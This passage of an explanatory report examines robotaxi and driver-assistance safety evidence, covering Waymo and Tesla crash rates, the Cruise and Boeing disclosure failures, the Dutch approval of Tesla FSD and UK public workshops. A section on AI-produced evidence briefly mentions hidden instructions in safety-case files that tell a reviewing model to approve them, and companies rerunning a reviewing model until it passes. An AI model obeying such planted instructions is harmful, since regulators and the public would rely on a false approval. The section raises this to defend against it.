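The intervals are calculated from the counts, with the human figures taken as exact. They show how far luck could have shifted each result, and none comes close to zero. The last two rows are also relevant to the worry that automated vehicles might cut total injuries while endangering cyclists. Waymo's cars improved on human drivers at least as much for people outside cars as for everyone else.

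Waymo's weakest result is for rear-end crashes, with 88 involving injuries against an expected 169. The company counts every crash regardless of who caused it, so you can't tell from this figure how often its car was in front.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, published an independent check in July, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted only crashes in federal reports from 2021 to 2024 that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Because 64 is a small count, the reduction could be from about 60 to 76 percent. For injury crashes alone, the institute found an 81 percent reduction, almost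 exactly Waymo's own figure.

Together, these results show that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets where they operate. The results don't cover freeways, which Waymo leaves out because it has driven few miles there. So when California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026, the company could not cite this record in response.

### Tesla and the missing mileage

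Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and ten involving Zoox, but could not tell whether those counts were high or low for the miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, but a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

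Tesla does occasionally announce mileage. In July 2026 it told investors that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with zero "notable" incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If this means nobody was hurt, the rule of three puts the rate of injury crashes below 7.9 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25, so a record this short with no injuries is compatible with a car more than twice as dangerous as a human driver.

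The newest count comes from an analyst's blog that is critical of Tesla. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) found 24 driverless crashes in federal reports from May through September, over nearly 2 million miles. Fifteen of them happened in August and September. In three crashes since Tesla removed its safety monitors, a remote employee was driving the car. Other crashes involved no mistake by Tesla. In *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, Alvarez (2026) points out that both incidents reported from mid-June to mid-July involved a human driver hitting a stationary Tesla.

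Twelve crashes per million miles looks terrible beside 4.06 for human drivers. Fortune (2026) had drawn a similar conclusion in February from 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, judging human drivers at least four times safer. But companies must report bumps that people usually settle between themselves. IIHS judged only 22 percent of the crashes it reviewed serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla, about five of the 24 would count. That is 2.5 per million miles, with an interval from 0.8 to 5.8, so Tesla's cars could be much safer than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous. (The true share is probably higher than 22 percent, because a 2025 rule change removed many trivial incidents from the reports.)

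At least one of the 24 crashes put somebody in the hospital. If it was the only one with an injury, the upper end of the interval for Tesla's injury rate is 2.8 per million miles, just below the Austin benchmark. A second injury crash would raise it to 3.6, just above the benchmark. Tesla has driven so few miles that one injury crash can change whether it appears safer than human drivers.

The mileage is uncertain too. Electrek reported that Tesla's unsupervised total had grown by at least 620,000 miles in six weeks, to about a million. If the true figure through September were 1 million instead of 2 million, every rate here would double. Tesla also publishes crash data for its supervised system, but a human driver monitors those cars. Senator Markey's office has warned that a crash violent enough to disable a car's communications may be missing from that data.

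### Which human drivers?

IIHS and Waymo disagree about Waymo's safety record in San Francisco. The institute found 35 percent fewer crashes there, compared with 76 percent fewer in Phoenix. Waymo claims 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, its best result in any city. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, but the choice of benchmark probably matters too. Waymo's own injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate it uses for comparison ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The size of the reduction therefore depends heavily on the human rate.

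Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury crash rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 percent of all injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The airbag figures have no such adjustment and also show an 82 percent reduction, so the adjustment can't explain most of the result.

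Critics often object that the average driver is too low a bar, and Britain's draft principles instead use a careful and competent driver. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. A rough test is still possible with assumed numbers. If impaired and distracted drivers caused half of all injury crashes while driving a tenth of the miles, everyone else's injury crash rate would be 56 percent of the average. Waymo's rate would still be about two-thirds lower than that.

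The average also includes old cars without automatic emergency braking, as ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* points out. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this by also comparing Waymo with drivers of recent models. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes the study's finding that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. The insurers' trade association NAMIC is asking for more data on the frequency, severity, cause and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently, according to Washington (2026) in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

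Crash rates per mile don't account for the extra miles robotaxis drive without riders. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, it drives two miles for a trip that would take one in a private car. The reduction in injury crashes is then about 64 percent per trip, compared with 82 percent per mile. That is still a large reduction, and empty miles would have to outnumber occupied ones by more than four to one to cancel it.

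None of these benchmarks quite fits public transit. A city replacing its buses needs to know how often buses with professional drivers hurt people on the same routes, including passengers who fall when the bus brakes. Waymo has looked for comparable public figures on taxis and ride-hailing drivers and found none. Transit agencies are better able to produce such figures because they know how far their buses run and who gets hurt on them.

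### Easier routes

A company could improve its record by sticking to quiet streets. Waymo guards against this by weighting the human benchmark to match where in a city its own cars drive. If they drive a third of their miles downtown, the human crash rate downtown gets a third of the weight in the benchmark.

The method can't adjust for time of day, because the public mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates rise late at night, so a service that ran only from nine to five would look safer than it should, and a robotaxi company that is busiest when the bars close might look less safe than it should.

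The five areas get almost no snow, so the 271 million miles provide very little evidence about driving in it. A regulator in Minneapolis could reasonably use the record to judge driving in July and ask for separate evidence about January.

### Software that changed after the miles

Waymo combines every version of its software into one total, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each comparison. Researchers have often done the same when measuring safety features such as automatic braking. But a large total can hide a recent decline in safety. Suppose an update doubled the injury rate and the fleet drove 10 million miles before anybody noticed. That would add about seven crashes to the 183, and the overall reduction would fall from 82 to 81 percent.

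The time needed to show that a new software version is safe depends on the size of the fleet. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. To show that an update is no worse than human drivers, a fleet must drive about 14 million miles without such a crash. Waymo could do that in under four weeks. A start-up with 20 cars averaging 150 miles a day each would take 13 years, and would have replaced the software many times by then.

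A company has to judge an update mainly by evidence other than its crash record, such as simulation and its safety case. Waymo reviews a release beforehand to decide whether it is safe enough, then uses the crash record to check whether that review process is working. A regulator could ask companies to report crash figures for the newest version alongside the lifetime total, and to release updates to part of the fleet first.

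### Faults that arrive together

Miles are also the wrong unit for measuring experience with events that hit a whole fleet at once. If 1,000 cars go through the same power failure, that counts as one test of the fleet, however far the cars drive that day. The right measure is the number of such events the service has been through, which depends on how many years it has run and in how many cities.

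By mid-2026, Waymo had offered public service in each of its five areas for between one and six years, or about 16 years in total. In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped across the city. Even without that failure, the rule of three would exclude only citywide failures more frequent than about once every five years in each city. A regulator would learn more about the danger from an earthquake through one well-designed drill than through another 100 million miles of ordinary driving.

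### Harm without a collision

A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine for four minutes adds nothing to the crash count. Waymo's figures include crashes in which someone runs into its stopped car, but not the delay to everyone behind it. They also leave out cases in which a cyclist swerves to avoid a Waymo and falls without touching it, because crash data for human drivers usually don't record the car the cyclist avoided. The figures also exclude cases in which a Waymo passes a stopped school bus or drives into a construction zone without hitting anything.

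A fair comparison would require the same counts for human drivers, but hardly anyone collects them. San Francisco's firefighters counted the driverless cars that got in their way in 2023 but had no matching count of double-parked vans. A regulator can still set an absolute limit, such as no more than one blocked emergency vehicle per million miles, and require companies to report every case. Fire departments could check the reports against their own logs.

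### Using a record to make a decision

Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot projects and scheduled reviews, because only service on real roads produces enough evidence. A regulator could set statistical thresholds for such a review. Suppose a new company asks to run 100 robotaxis in Phoenix for a year, at 150 miles a day each. Human drivers would have about 11 injury crashes over the same distance, about 5.5 million miles. If the company has five or fewer, it has shown with 95 percent confidence that it does better than human drivers there. If it has 17 or more, it has shown that it does worse. A fleet as good as Waymo's in Phoenix would have five or fewer about 91 percent of the time.

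The regulator has to decide before the year begins what to do if the count is between 6 and 16. It might let the company continue with the same 100 cars, or make it stop until it can prove that they are safer. Continuing exposes people on the street to a system that may be bad, while stopping leaves them exposed to the risk from human drivers for longer. The regulator can't use the record to decide which is fairer.

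The level of confidence is also a choice. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50 percent for vehicle components. Measured against the 2026 death rate, meeting that standard would take 68 million miles without a death, while 99 percent confidence would take 451 million. Somebody also has to allow the first 100 cars onto the street before they have any driverless record there.

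## Whether evidence from the applicant can be trusted

A regulator who sets a limit of five injury crashes for 100 robotaxis in Phoenix needs to know about every crash, but the company applying for permission usually does the counting. A company with 17 injury crashes could pass the review by reporting five. The company also owns the sensors, runs the simulations, writes the safety case and employs most of the people who would notice a mistake.

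An applicant that invents data takes a risk, because an injured person or a former employee can expose it. The problems at Cruise and Boeing came mostly from information the companies left out.

### Twenty feet in San Francisco

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

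Engineers from the consultancy Exponent later found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to clear the lane. One of the car's side cameras had the woman's legs in view the whole time.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise staff met several government agencies that day. They did not mention the dragging because they planned to show officials a video of the whole event. In some of the meetings, a poor internet connection disrupted the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise maintained that it had shown everything. The department learned of the dragging from another agency, received the full recording on October 13, and suspended Cruise's permits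 on October 24, partly for misrepresenting safety information.

A bad connection can't explain the omission in the written reports. The report Cruise sent to NHTSA the day after the crash described the collision but left out the dragging, and so did a follow-up report ten days after the crash.

Quinn Emanuel did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, and managers' preoccupation with correcting news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the first impact. That explanation is believable, although Cruise was paying the firm. The managers focused on the true and important fact that a human driver had hit the woman first, and neglected the fact that regulators most needed.

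California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors lost about $2.7 billion on Cruise in 2023, so the three penalties, about $2.1 million in total, equaled roughly seven hours of that year's losses. The suspension hurt far more, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

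### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

Cruise withheld information from regulators outside the company. At Boeing, some of the people who had information the regulator lacked were doing the regulator's work.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. For decades it has let makers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, and the current version of this arrangement is called Organization Designation Authorization. The maker pays these employees and the FAA supervises them. They know the aircraft better than any outsider, and the FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's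 inspector general.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time and needed two kinds of signal to start. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped one of the signals, so a single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

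Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS came on by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond in four seconds. At low speed, the final version of MCAS moved the tail by about 0.27 degrees per second, so the tail would move about 1.1 degrees if a pilot took four seconds to react and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten. At least four of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that anyone had passed it on to the agency.

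Minutes of a 2013 meeting show that Boeing employees feared calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who decided on training did not know that MCAS now worked at low speeds. Later that year the chief technical pilot discovered the change in a simulator and messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

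A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions concluded in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete function. An FAA official could have checked each document carefully, found nothing false in it and still not learned what the software could do.

In 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened it. Makers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot. The FAA must also check a maker's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain safety findings. It approves the employees whom a maker chooses for the delegated work, and the law penalizes managers who interfere with them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of such employees who responded perceived undue pressure. An expert panel that Congress set up reported in 2024 that Boeing's structure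 still left room for retaliation.

The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing in 2026. It renewed the company's authority for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing the final airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA's own inspectors issue them in alternating weeks.

### Tesla announces a date

A regulator that runs its own tests depends less on what a company chooses to disclose. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, ran its own tests of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes on ordinary streets. RDW stresses that drivers may take their hands off the wheel but remain responsible and must be able to take over immediately. The case is still relevant to robotaxis because Elon Musk has told analysts that Tesla will seek approval for them in Europe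 next, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026).

EU rules allow hands-free driving only on highways, so Tesla needed an exemption for new technology. One national authority examines the system and can approve it for its own country. Other countries may accept that approval individually, or a committee of all member states can vote to extend it to the whole EU. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that the applicant must show the new technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require.

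On November 22, 2025, Tesla announced on X that RDW had committed to approving the system in February 2026, and urged Tesla drivers to thank the agency. RDW corrected Tesla, saying they had agreed that Tesla was expected to demonstrate in February that the system met the requirements. It was not yet certain that they would keep to that schedule. RDW also asked drivers to stop contacting it, because their messages took up customer service time and would have "no impact whatsoever" on the schedule. Tesla later published another expected date, and RDW replied only that it was reviewing the final test results. RDW approved the system on April 10, 2026.

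The public campaign did not get Tesla the date it wanted, but private pressure seems to have achieved more. *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026) summarizes emails that Reuters obtained through freedom of information requests. In April 2025 RDW billed Tesla €365,000 for five months' work. Tesla called the amount extremely high and withheld payment until it got an hour-by-hour account for every employee involved. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the agency could adjust or reduce its checks. Tesla wanted to submit its own test reports instead of having inspectors on site. RDW offered to watch some tests remotely and agreed to tell Tesla in advance about planned tests. RDW says such exchanges affect neither its independence nor the thoroughness of its review.

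It is ordinary for a maker to know when to bring the car and, in the EU, to pay for its own approval. But a maker can also choose which country's authority to apply to, so an authority with a reputation for long and expensive reviews may lose business to those in other countries.

### "Trust us on this"

Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks whether the agency could publish its evidence, how the car judges that a driver holding a phone has hands "available", and whether RDW tested the system at night. It also asks how the agency assessed drivers' overconfidence after weeks or months of use, and whether it knew that NHTSA was investigating the American version for running red lights. RDW's general manager had already told Reuters,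 "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively."

In June, Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) described a presentation in which Tesla told Swedish officials that the system could have saved 32,000 lives. That figure assumes that a Tesla replaces every vehicle in the United States, including motorcycles and freight trucks. Tesla also compared its own crashes that set off an airbag with a national crash rate that included much milder ones. This would make any car look safer, because the milder crashes count toward the national rate but not toward the car's own.

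The next day a Dutch member of parliament, Habtamu de Hoop, asked the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, to pause the approval. Karremans refused, saying that the disputed figures had "played no part" in RDW's assessment and that the agency had relied on its own testing (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). He said he would consider sharing RDW's research with parliament.

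After the debate, RDW described its method in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Over 18 months it had tested for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including over 1,000 test runs. It had compared data from test vehicles that had the system with data from recent Teslas without it. Its specialists had checked that Tesla's data were complete and accurate and reviewed the company's statistical analysis.

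The minister's answer was true of the American figures, but the approval also relied on data that Tesla had collected in Europe. RDW's account of its tests includes 1.8 million km of European driving. Its testers can't have driven that far themselves, because doing so in 3,000 hours would mean averaging 600 km/h. Most of the distance must have come from Tesla's test cars, with RDW checking how the company gathered and analyzed the data. Checking a maker's data is reasonable, but it is weaker than the phrase "own testing" suggests.

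RDW adds that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system "without any relevant incidents", but it does not define "relevant". About five people die for every billion kilometers driven in the Netherlands, so drivers without the system would probably also cover 24 million km without a death. The record also comes from the system and an attentive human working together, so it does not support removing the human. To learn more, the agency is requiring Tesla to report every month instead of every year.

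Outsiders can't check any of this, because RDW has not released its test results. Tesla had pushed for secrecy from the start. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that in April 2025 Tesla asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document, and held back further information until the matter was settled. RDW says it decides for itself what counts as a trade secret. Oliver Carsten, a professor at the University of Leeds who has helped write European rules on automated driving, saw no reason why details of the tests and Tesla's performance couldn't be public.

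In April, RDW concluded that Tesla's system was "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it called the system "at least as safe". It published no data to support either claim, so outsiders can't tell whether new evidence weakened its conclusion or RDW just chose more careful wording. Both claims compare the system with other driver-assistance systems, so they don't show whether it is safer than driving without one.

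Other governments could see some of the data withheld from the public. Norway's road authority reviewed data from RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, and told drivers that the statistics Tesla publicized made the cars look safer than RDW's data did.

### One review, many countries

Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that by September 2026 Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch certificate without doing any tests of their own. With the Netherlands, six countries allowed the system on the basis of one examination, so any fault that RDW, the Dutch regulator, missed would have gone undetected in all six.

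Finland's transport agency, Traficom, examined the system more closely before deciding. It thought well of the system overall and found that it often made safer decisions than a human. But it noted that a driver with hands off the wheel has to take hold of it before correcting a mistake, perhaps while the wheel is turning. It also asked how the system would overtake on hilly, winding two-way roads, which are common in Finland. And it questioned a setting that let drivers set the car to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50 percent. Tesla argued that the car needs some leeway when it misreads the limit or when other traffic is going faster.

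In a 50 km/h zone, Tesla's 50 percent speed margin allowed 75 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it would be 2.25 times as long. A Swedish investigator wrote in April that he was "quite surprised" to learn that the system could speed at all. Nobody had hidden the setting from RDW, which examined the system for 18 months and approved it. The other countries were disputing a judgment about acceptable risk, which no test result could have settled. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved a reduction to 10 percent in November at Tesla's request. RDW also approved a less misleading name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

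The EU had not decided by early December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 percent of the population. The committee had met twice without voting and had postponed its next meeting to December 15, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes a vote that day as possible. By early December, nearly a dozen countries had followed the Dutch, including Italy. Germany's transport minister also favored quick approval, as Stan (2026) reported in October in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, while France had objected in July to speeding and weak driver monitoring. If the proposal fails, the approval remains valid in the Netherlands, and other countries can still decide for themselves.

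The committee meets in private and takes no evidence from the public. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* also points out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB, the American agency that reconstructed Uber's crash in Tempe. If the system contributes to a fatal crash in Europe, no independent European investigator will examine whether RDW missed something.

### Five safeguards

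| Safeguard | What it would have caught |
|---|---|
| The regulator gets the raw data | The Cruise car moving off with the woman underneath it |
| The assessor chooses the tests | Pilots' slow response when a faulty sensor set off MCAS |
| Someone independent checks the whole system | The growth of MCAS from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees |
| The law punishes omissions | Nothing directly, but the employees who knew would have had more reason to speak up |
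| The authority publishes its reasons | The 50 percent speed setting, before other countries accepted the Dutch approval |

Raw data would be easiest to require after a crash. A permit could require the company to send the regulator, within a day, all unedited camera footage from 30 seconds before an injury to five minutes after it. The rule would have to cover the whole period, because footage of the Cruise crash that ended when the car first stopped would have been genuine but badly misleading. A regulator can't watch everything a fleet of 4,000 cars records on an ordinary day, but it can request footage from randomly chosen days and places.

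Having the assessor choose the tests works only if the company doesn't know her choices in advance. Suppose a city has 200 kinds of junction and a driverless bus handles 20 of them badly. If the company picks 30 for a demonstration, it can avoid all 20. If the assessor picks 30 at random, the chance of missing every bad one is about 3 percent. But if she sends the company her list a month early, engineers can tune the bus for those 30 junctions, and she would no longer learn much about the other 170. RDW's agreement to share its test plans therefore matters, though how much depends on the detail Tesla got.

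An independent checker needs some protection from financial pressure by the applicant. Boeing paid the engineers who checked its aircraft, and Tesla argued with RDW over the bill. An applicant could instead pay a fixed fee into a fund in advance, so that it can't withhold the money later. The checker also needs a single description of the whole system that includes every change since the last version, because the FAA received information about MCAS in pieces and never had a complete description.

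Penalties have to be large enough that a company expects to lose more by hiding a fault than by disclosing it. If disclosure would lose the company $40 million in business, and an omission has a one in five chance of being discovered, the fine has to exceed $200 million. Cruise's $2.1 million in penalties is far below that. Losing the permit is a much stronger deterrent. Regulators can also make omissions harder by asking more specific questions. If they ask on a crash form, "Did the vehicle move after the first impact?", the company must either disclose the dragging or lie in writing, and fewer employees will write a lie than leave a detail out of a summary.

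Published reasons have to leave out some things, such as source code, but they can include the list of tests, the number the system failed, the standard it was measured against and the risks the authority accepted. Residents and foreign officials would learn a good deal from the news that a car had failed three of 200 night tests, while a company would learn little about its competitor's software.

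### Logs, simulations and documents that AI produces

Each of these safeguards matters more when AI produces the evidence. A driverless bus already generates its own log, and a company can use one AI model to simulate the traffic and another to draft the safety case.

A log mixes recordings, such as camera images, with the software's interpretations, such as the label "side impact." Suppose a company uses a language model to summarize 10,000 incidents for the regulator. An accurate summary of the Cruise car's labels would describe a side impact followed by a pullover, which sounds routine. The software's mistake would reach the regulator without anyone having lied. The regulator therefore needs the recordings and should check a random sample of summaries against them. Hospital records and police reports can also reveal crashes that the software never registered.

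Simulations can share the blind spots of the system they test. If a company trains its driving software and its simulated traffic on the same recordings, and those contain hardly any cargo bikes, the software may handle cargo bikes badly and the simulator will seldom produce one, so even a billion simulated kilometers won't reveal the problem. An assessor can check the simulator by choosing 40 situations, having the company file its predictions for them, and then running them on a test track. If the simulated bus stops two meters short of a dummy and the real bus touches it, every simulated success with a margin of less than two meters becomes doubtful.

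When engineers had to write a safety case themselves, a muddled chapter often meant that they hadn't thought something through. An applicant can now use a language model to turn the same muddle into 3,000 fluent pages overnight, or to argue for a conclusion chosen in advance, as the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case did. An assessor can pick 60 references at random and open the test files they cite. If all 60 support the text, she can be about 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 5 percent of the references are bad. She can also question the engineer who signed each main claim, for example about why the bus would clear the tram tracks after a fault. If he can't explain it, even a good explanation in the document offers little reassurance.

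The assessor can use AI too, for example to search those 3,000 pages for contradictions. She should choose a model from a different developer than the one whose model drafted the pages, because two models from the same developer may share blind spots. She also has to screen the files for hidden instructions telling a reviewing model to approve them.

A regulator short of staff might let the company run the reviewing model and send in the result. That would repeat the Boeing arrangement with software in place of employees. Reviewers' fear of losing their jobs would no longer be a concern, but the company could run the model repeatedly and submit only a favorable result. If the model wrongly passed a flawed safety case one time in ten, and each run were independent, 20 attempts would give the company an 88 percent chance of at least one pass. The regulator should run the model itself or require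 the results of every attempt. The law should also hold the company responsible for whatever its AI leaves out, so that the company cannot excuse another false crash report by saying that nobody wrote it.

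## What the public says when it is asked properly

Even with complete and honest evidence, a regulator has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and it can ask the people who will bear that risk. Their answer depends a good deal on how it asks. In the Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), a June survey of 1,053 Londoners, 42 percent opposed robotaxis in London and 29 percent supported them. The same week, Britain's transport department published research in which, after a workshop, 73 percent of participants thought the planned safety standard for automated vehicles was reasonable.

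Both results may be accurate. The Londoners read one sentence about robotaxis and said whether they wanted them. The workshop participants learned about a safety standard, argued about it and then judged it.

### Four ways of asking

| Method | Who takes part | What they are told | What power they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | A sample weighted to match the population | A sentence or two | None |
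| Hearing | Invited witnesses and whoever can attend | What the other speakers say | None directly, but elected members are listening |
| Written consultation | Whoever replies | A long document, if they read it | Officials must consider replies but can reject them |
| Deliberative research | A few dozen recruited people | A briefing, with time for questions and discussion | None, unless the authority promises some |

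Written consultations mostly attract organizations. In 2025 the Department for Transport invited anyone to comment on the safety standard and got 80 responses, 65 of them from organizations. Nine came from insurers and seven from developers or manufacturers. None came from a disability group, though disabled people have much to gain or lose, depending on the quality of the service. Insurers' replies are useful because insurers know what data they need after a crash, but such replies should not be treated as a measure of public opinion.

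Hearings attract people with a direct stake. The London Assembly (2026), an elected body that checks the mayor's work, invited the public to one on robotaxis at 10am on a Tuesday in June, when most people are at work. Its transport committee also questioned operators, taxi representatives, officials, and experts from San Francisco and Oslo. The committee's report, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), covers congestion, job losses and passengers' personal safety as well as crashes. Hearings can also reveal things that no questionnaire covers, as when a blind man told the Minneapolis council about drivers who cancel on him.

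Deliberative research is meant to combine the range of ordinary people in a poll with the depth of a hearing. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes it as giving participants time to learn about a topic, consider different viewpoints and discuss trade-offs before they form a view.

### Six workshops in three places

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six such workshops, which the research company DG Cities ran with two partners. The 84 participants came from Leicester, a large city; Stirling, a much smaller one; and the villages around Acle in rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. Only 11 rural non-drivers came, partly because the journey to the venue in Norwich put people off, although they might be the group a driverless bus would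 help most.

Each workshop opened with a discussion of road safety. Participants then watched a video about automated vehicles, questioned an expert, and heard about the legal standard of a "careful and competent" driver. In groups, they sorted driving scenarios, discussed a trip to the hospital, and ranked cards describing different kinds of safety evidence. They filled in online surveys about a week before and after the workshop.

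People described careful and competent driving in terms of behaviors, such as spotting hazards early, giving cyclists room and slowing down for bad roads. They rarely mentioned crash rates. Rural drivers wanted a vehicle that could cope with farm machinery and reverse along a single-track lane. Some participants thought "careful and competent" left out consideration for others, or experience, since a 17-year-old who has just passed the test might qualify. A driving instructor who had taught for 22 years proposed an experienced instructor as the benchmark.

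Participants disagreed about how demanding the "careful and competent" standard was. Among the Stirling non-drivers, some thought only the best 5 percent of drivers met it, while another thought half did. Most drivers in all three places believed that most British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the Leicester non-drivers did. Casualty statistics mainly reinforced what people already thought. Those who trusted other drivers found the number of deaths and serious injuries small for the amount of driving, while those who didn't found it shockingly high.

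Most participants thought automated vehicles should drive better than the average driver. Some rural drivers expected them to "make no mistakes", while accepting that some risk would remain as long as humans drove on the same roads. A Leicester non-driver was more forgiving, pointing out that nobody bans all human drivers after one accident. But when facilitators described a crash, participants rarely excused it, and usually assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it.

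No participant suggested that companies should set the standard or check their own compliance. When asked afterward which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world crash figures. One Leicester driver feared that companies would impress everyone at first but that "things start getting diluted over the years".

### What changed their minds

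| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 33 | 61 |
| Not sure | 39 | 14 |
| No | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 87 | 84 |

The number of undecided people fell by 25 and the number of opponents by six, so the workshops seem to have won over the undecided more than the opponents. The share who agreed that the standard could apply to both humans and machines rose from 55 to 89 percent.

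Much of the change probably came from one graph, which ranked driving from dangerous up to careful and competent, with the average driver in between. The researchers found that people accepted the benchmark only once they understood that it set a higher standard than average driving. Learning what a phrase means is a good reason to change your mind about it, provided the explanation is right.

It is not clear that the public was asked properly about the "competent and careful driver" standard. In British law, anyone who drives below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver commits the offense of careless driving, so the phrase describes a minimum for everyone with a license. The research report calls it a "golden standard" and recommends defining it as the level of "the very best drivers". The government's draft principles fall between the two, since they compare vehicles with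 drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. If participants approved the standard of the best 5 percent of drivers and the transport secretary applies that of an ordinary sober driver, she can't claim their support.

### What reached the draft principles

| What participants wanted | What the draft does |
|---|---|
| A standard based on behavior | Bases its principles on behavior |
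| Proof that vehicles suit local roads | Requires them to take account of the territory where they run |
| Something better than the average driver | Requires driving "equivalent" to a careful and competent driver, which the department considers better than average |
| A concrete, measurable definition | Gives examples of good driving but no numerical target |
| Vehicles that explain what they are doing | Leaves explainability to other rules |
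| Continued checks after launch | Leaves the details to later rules, though the minister must report every year |

The first two rows can't be attributed to the workshops alone, because written responses had made similar points. But the Department for Transport did cite the workshops when it chose to focus on behavior. It also explained why it had rejected a numerical target that a participant had suggested.

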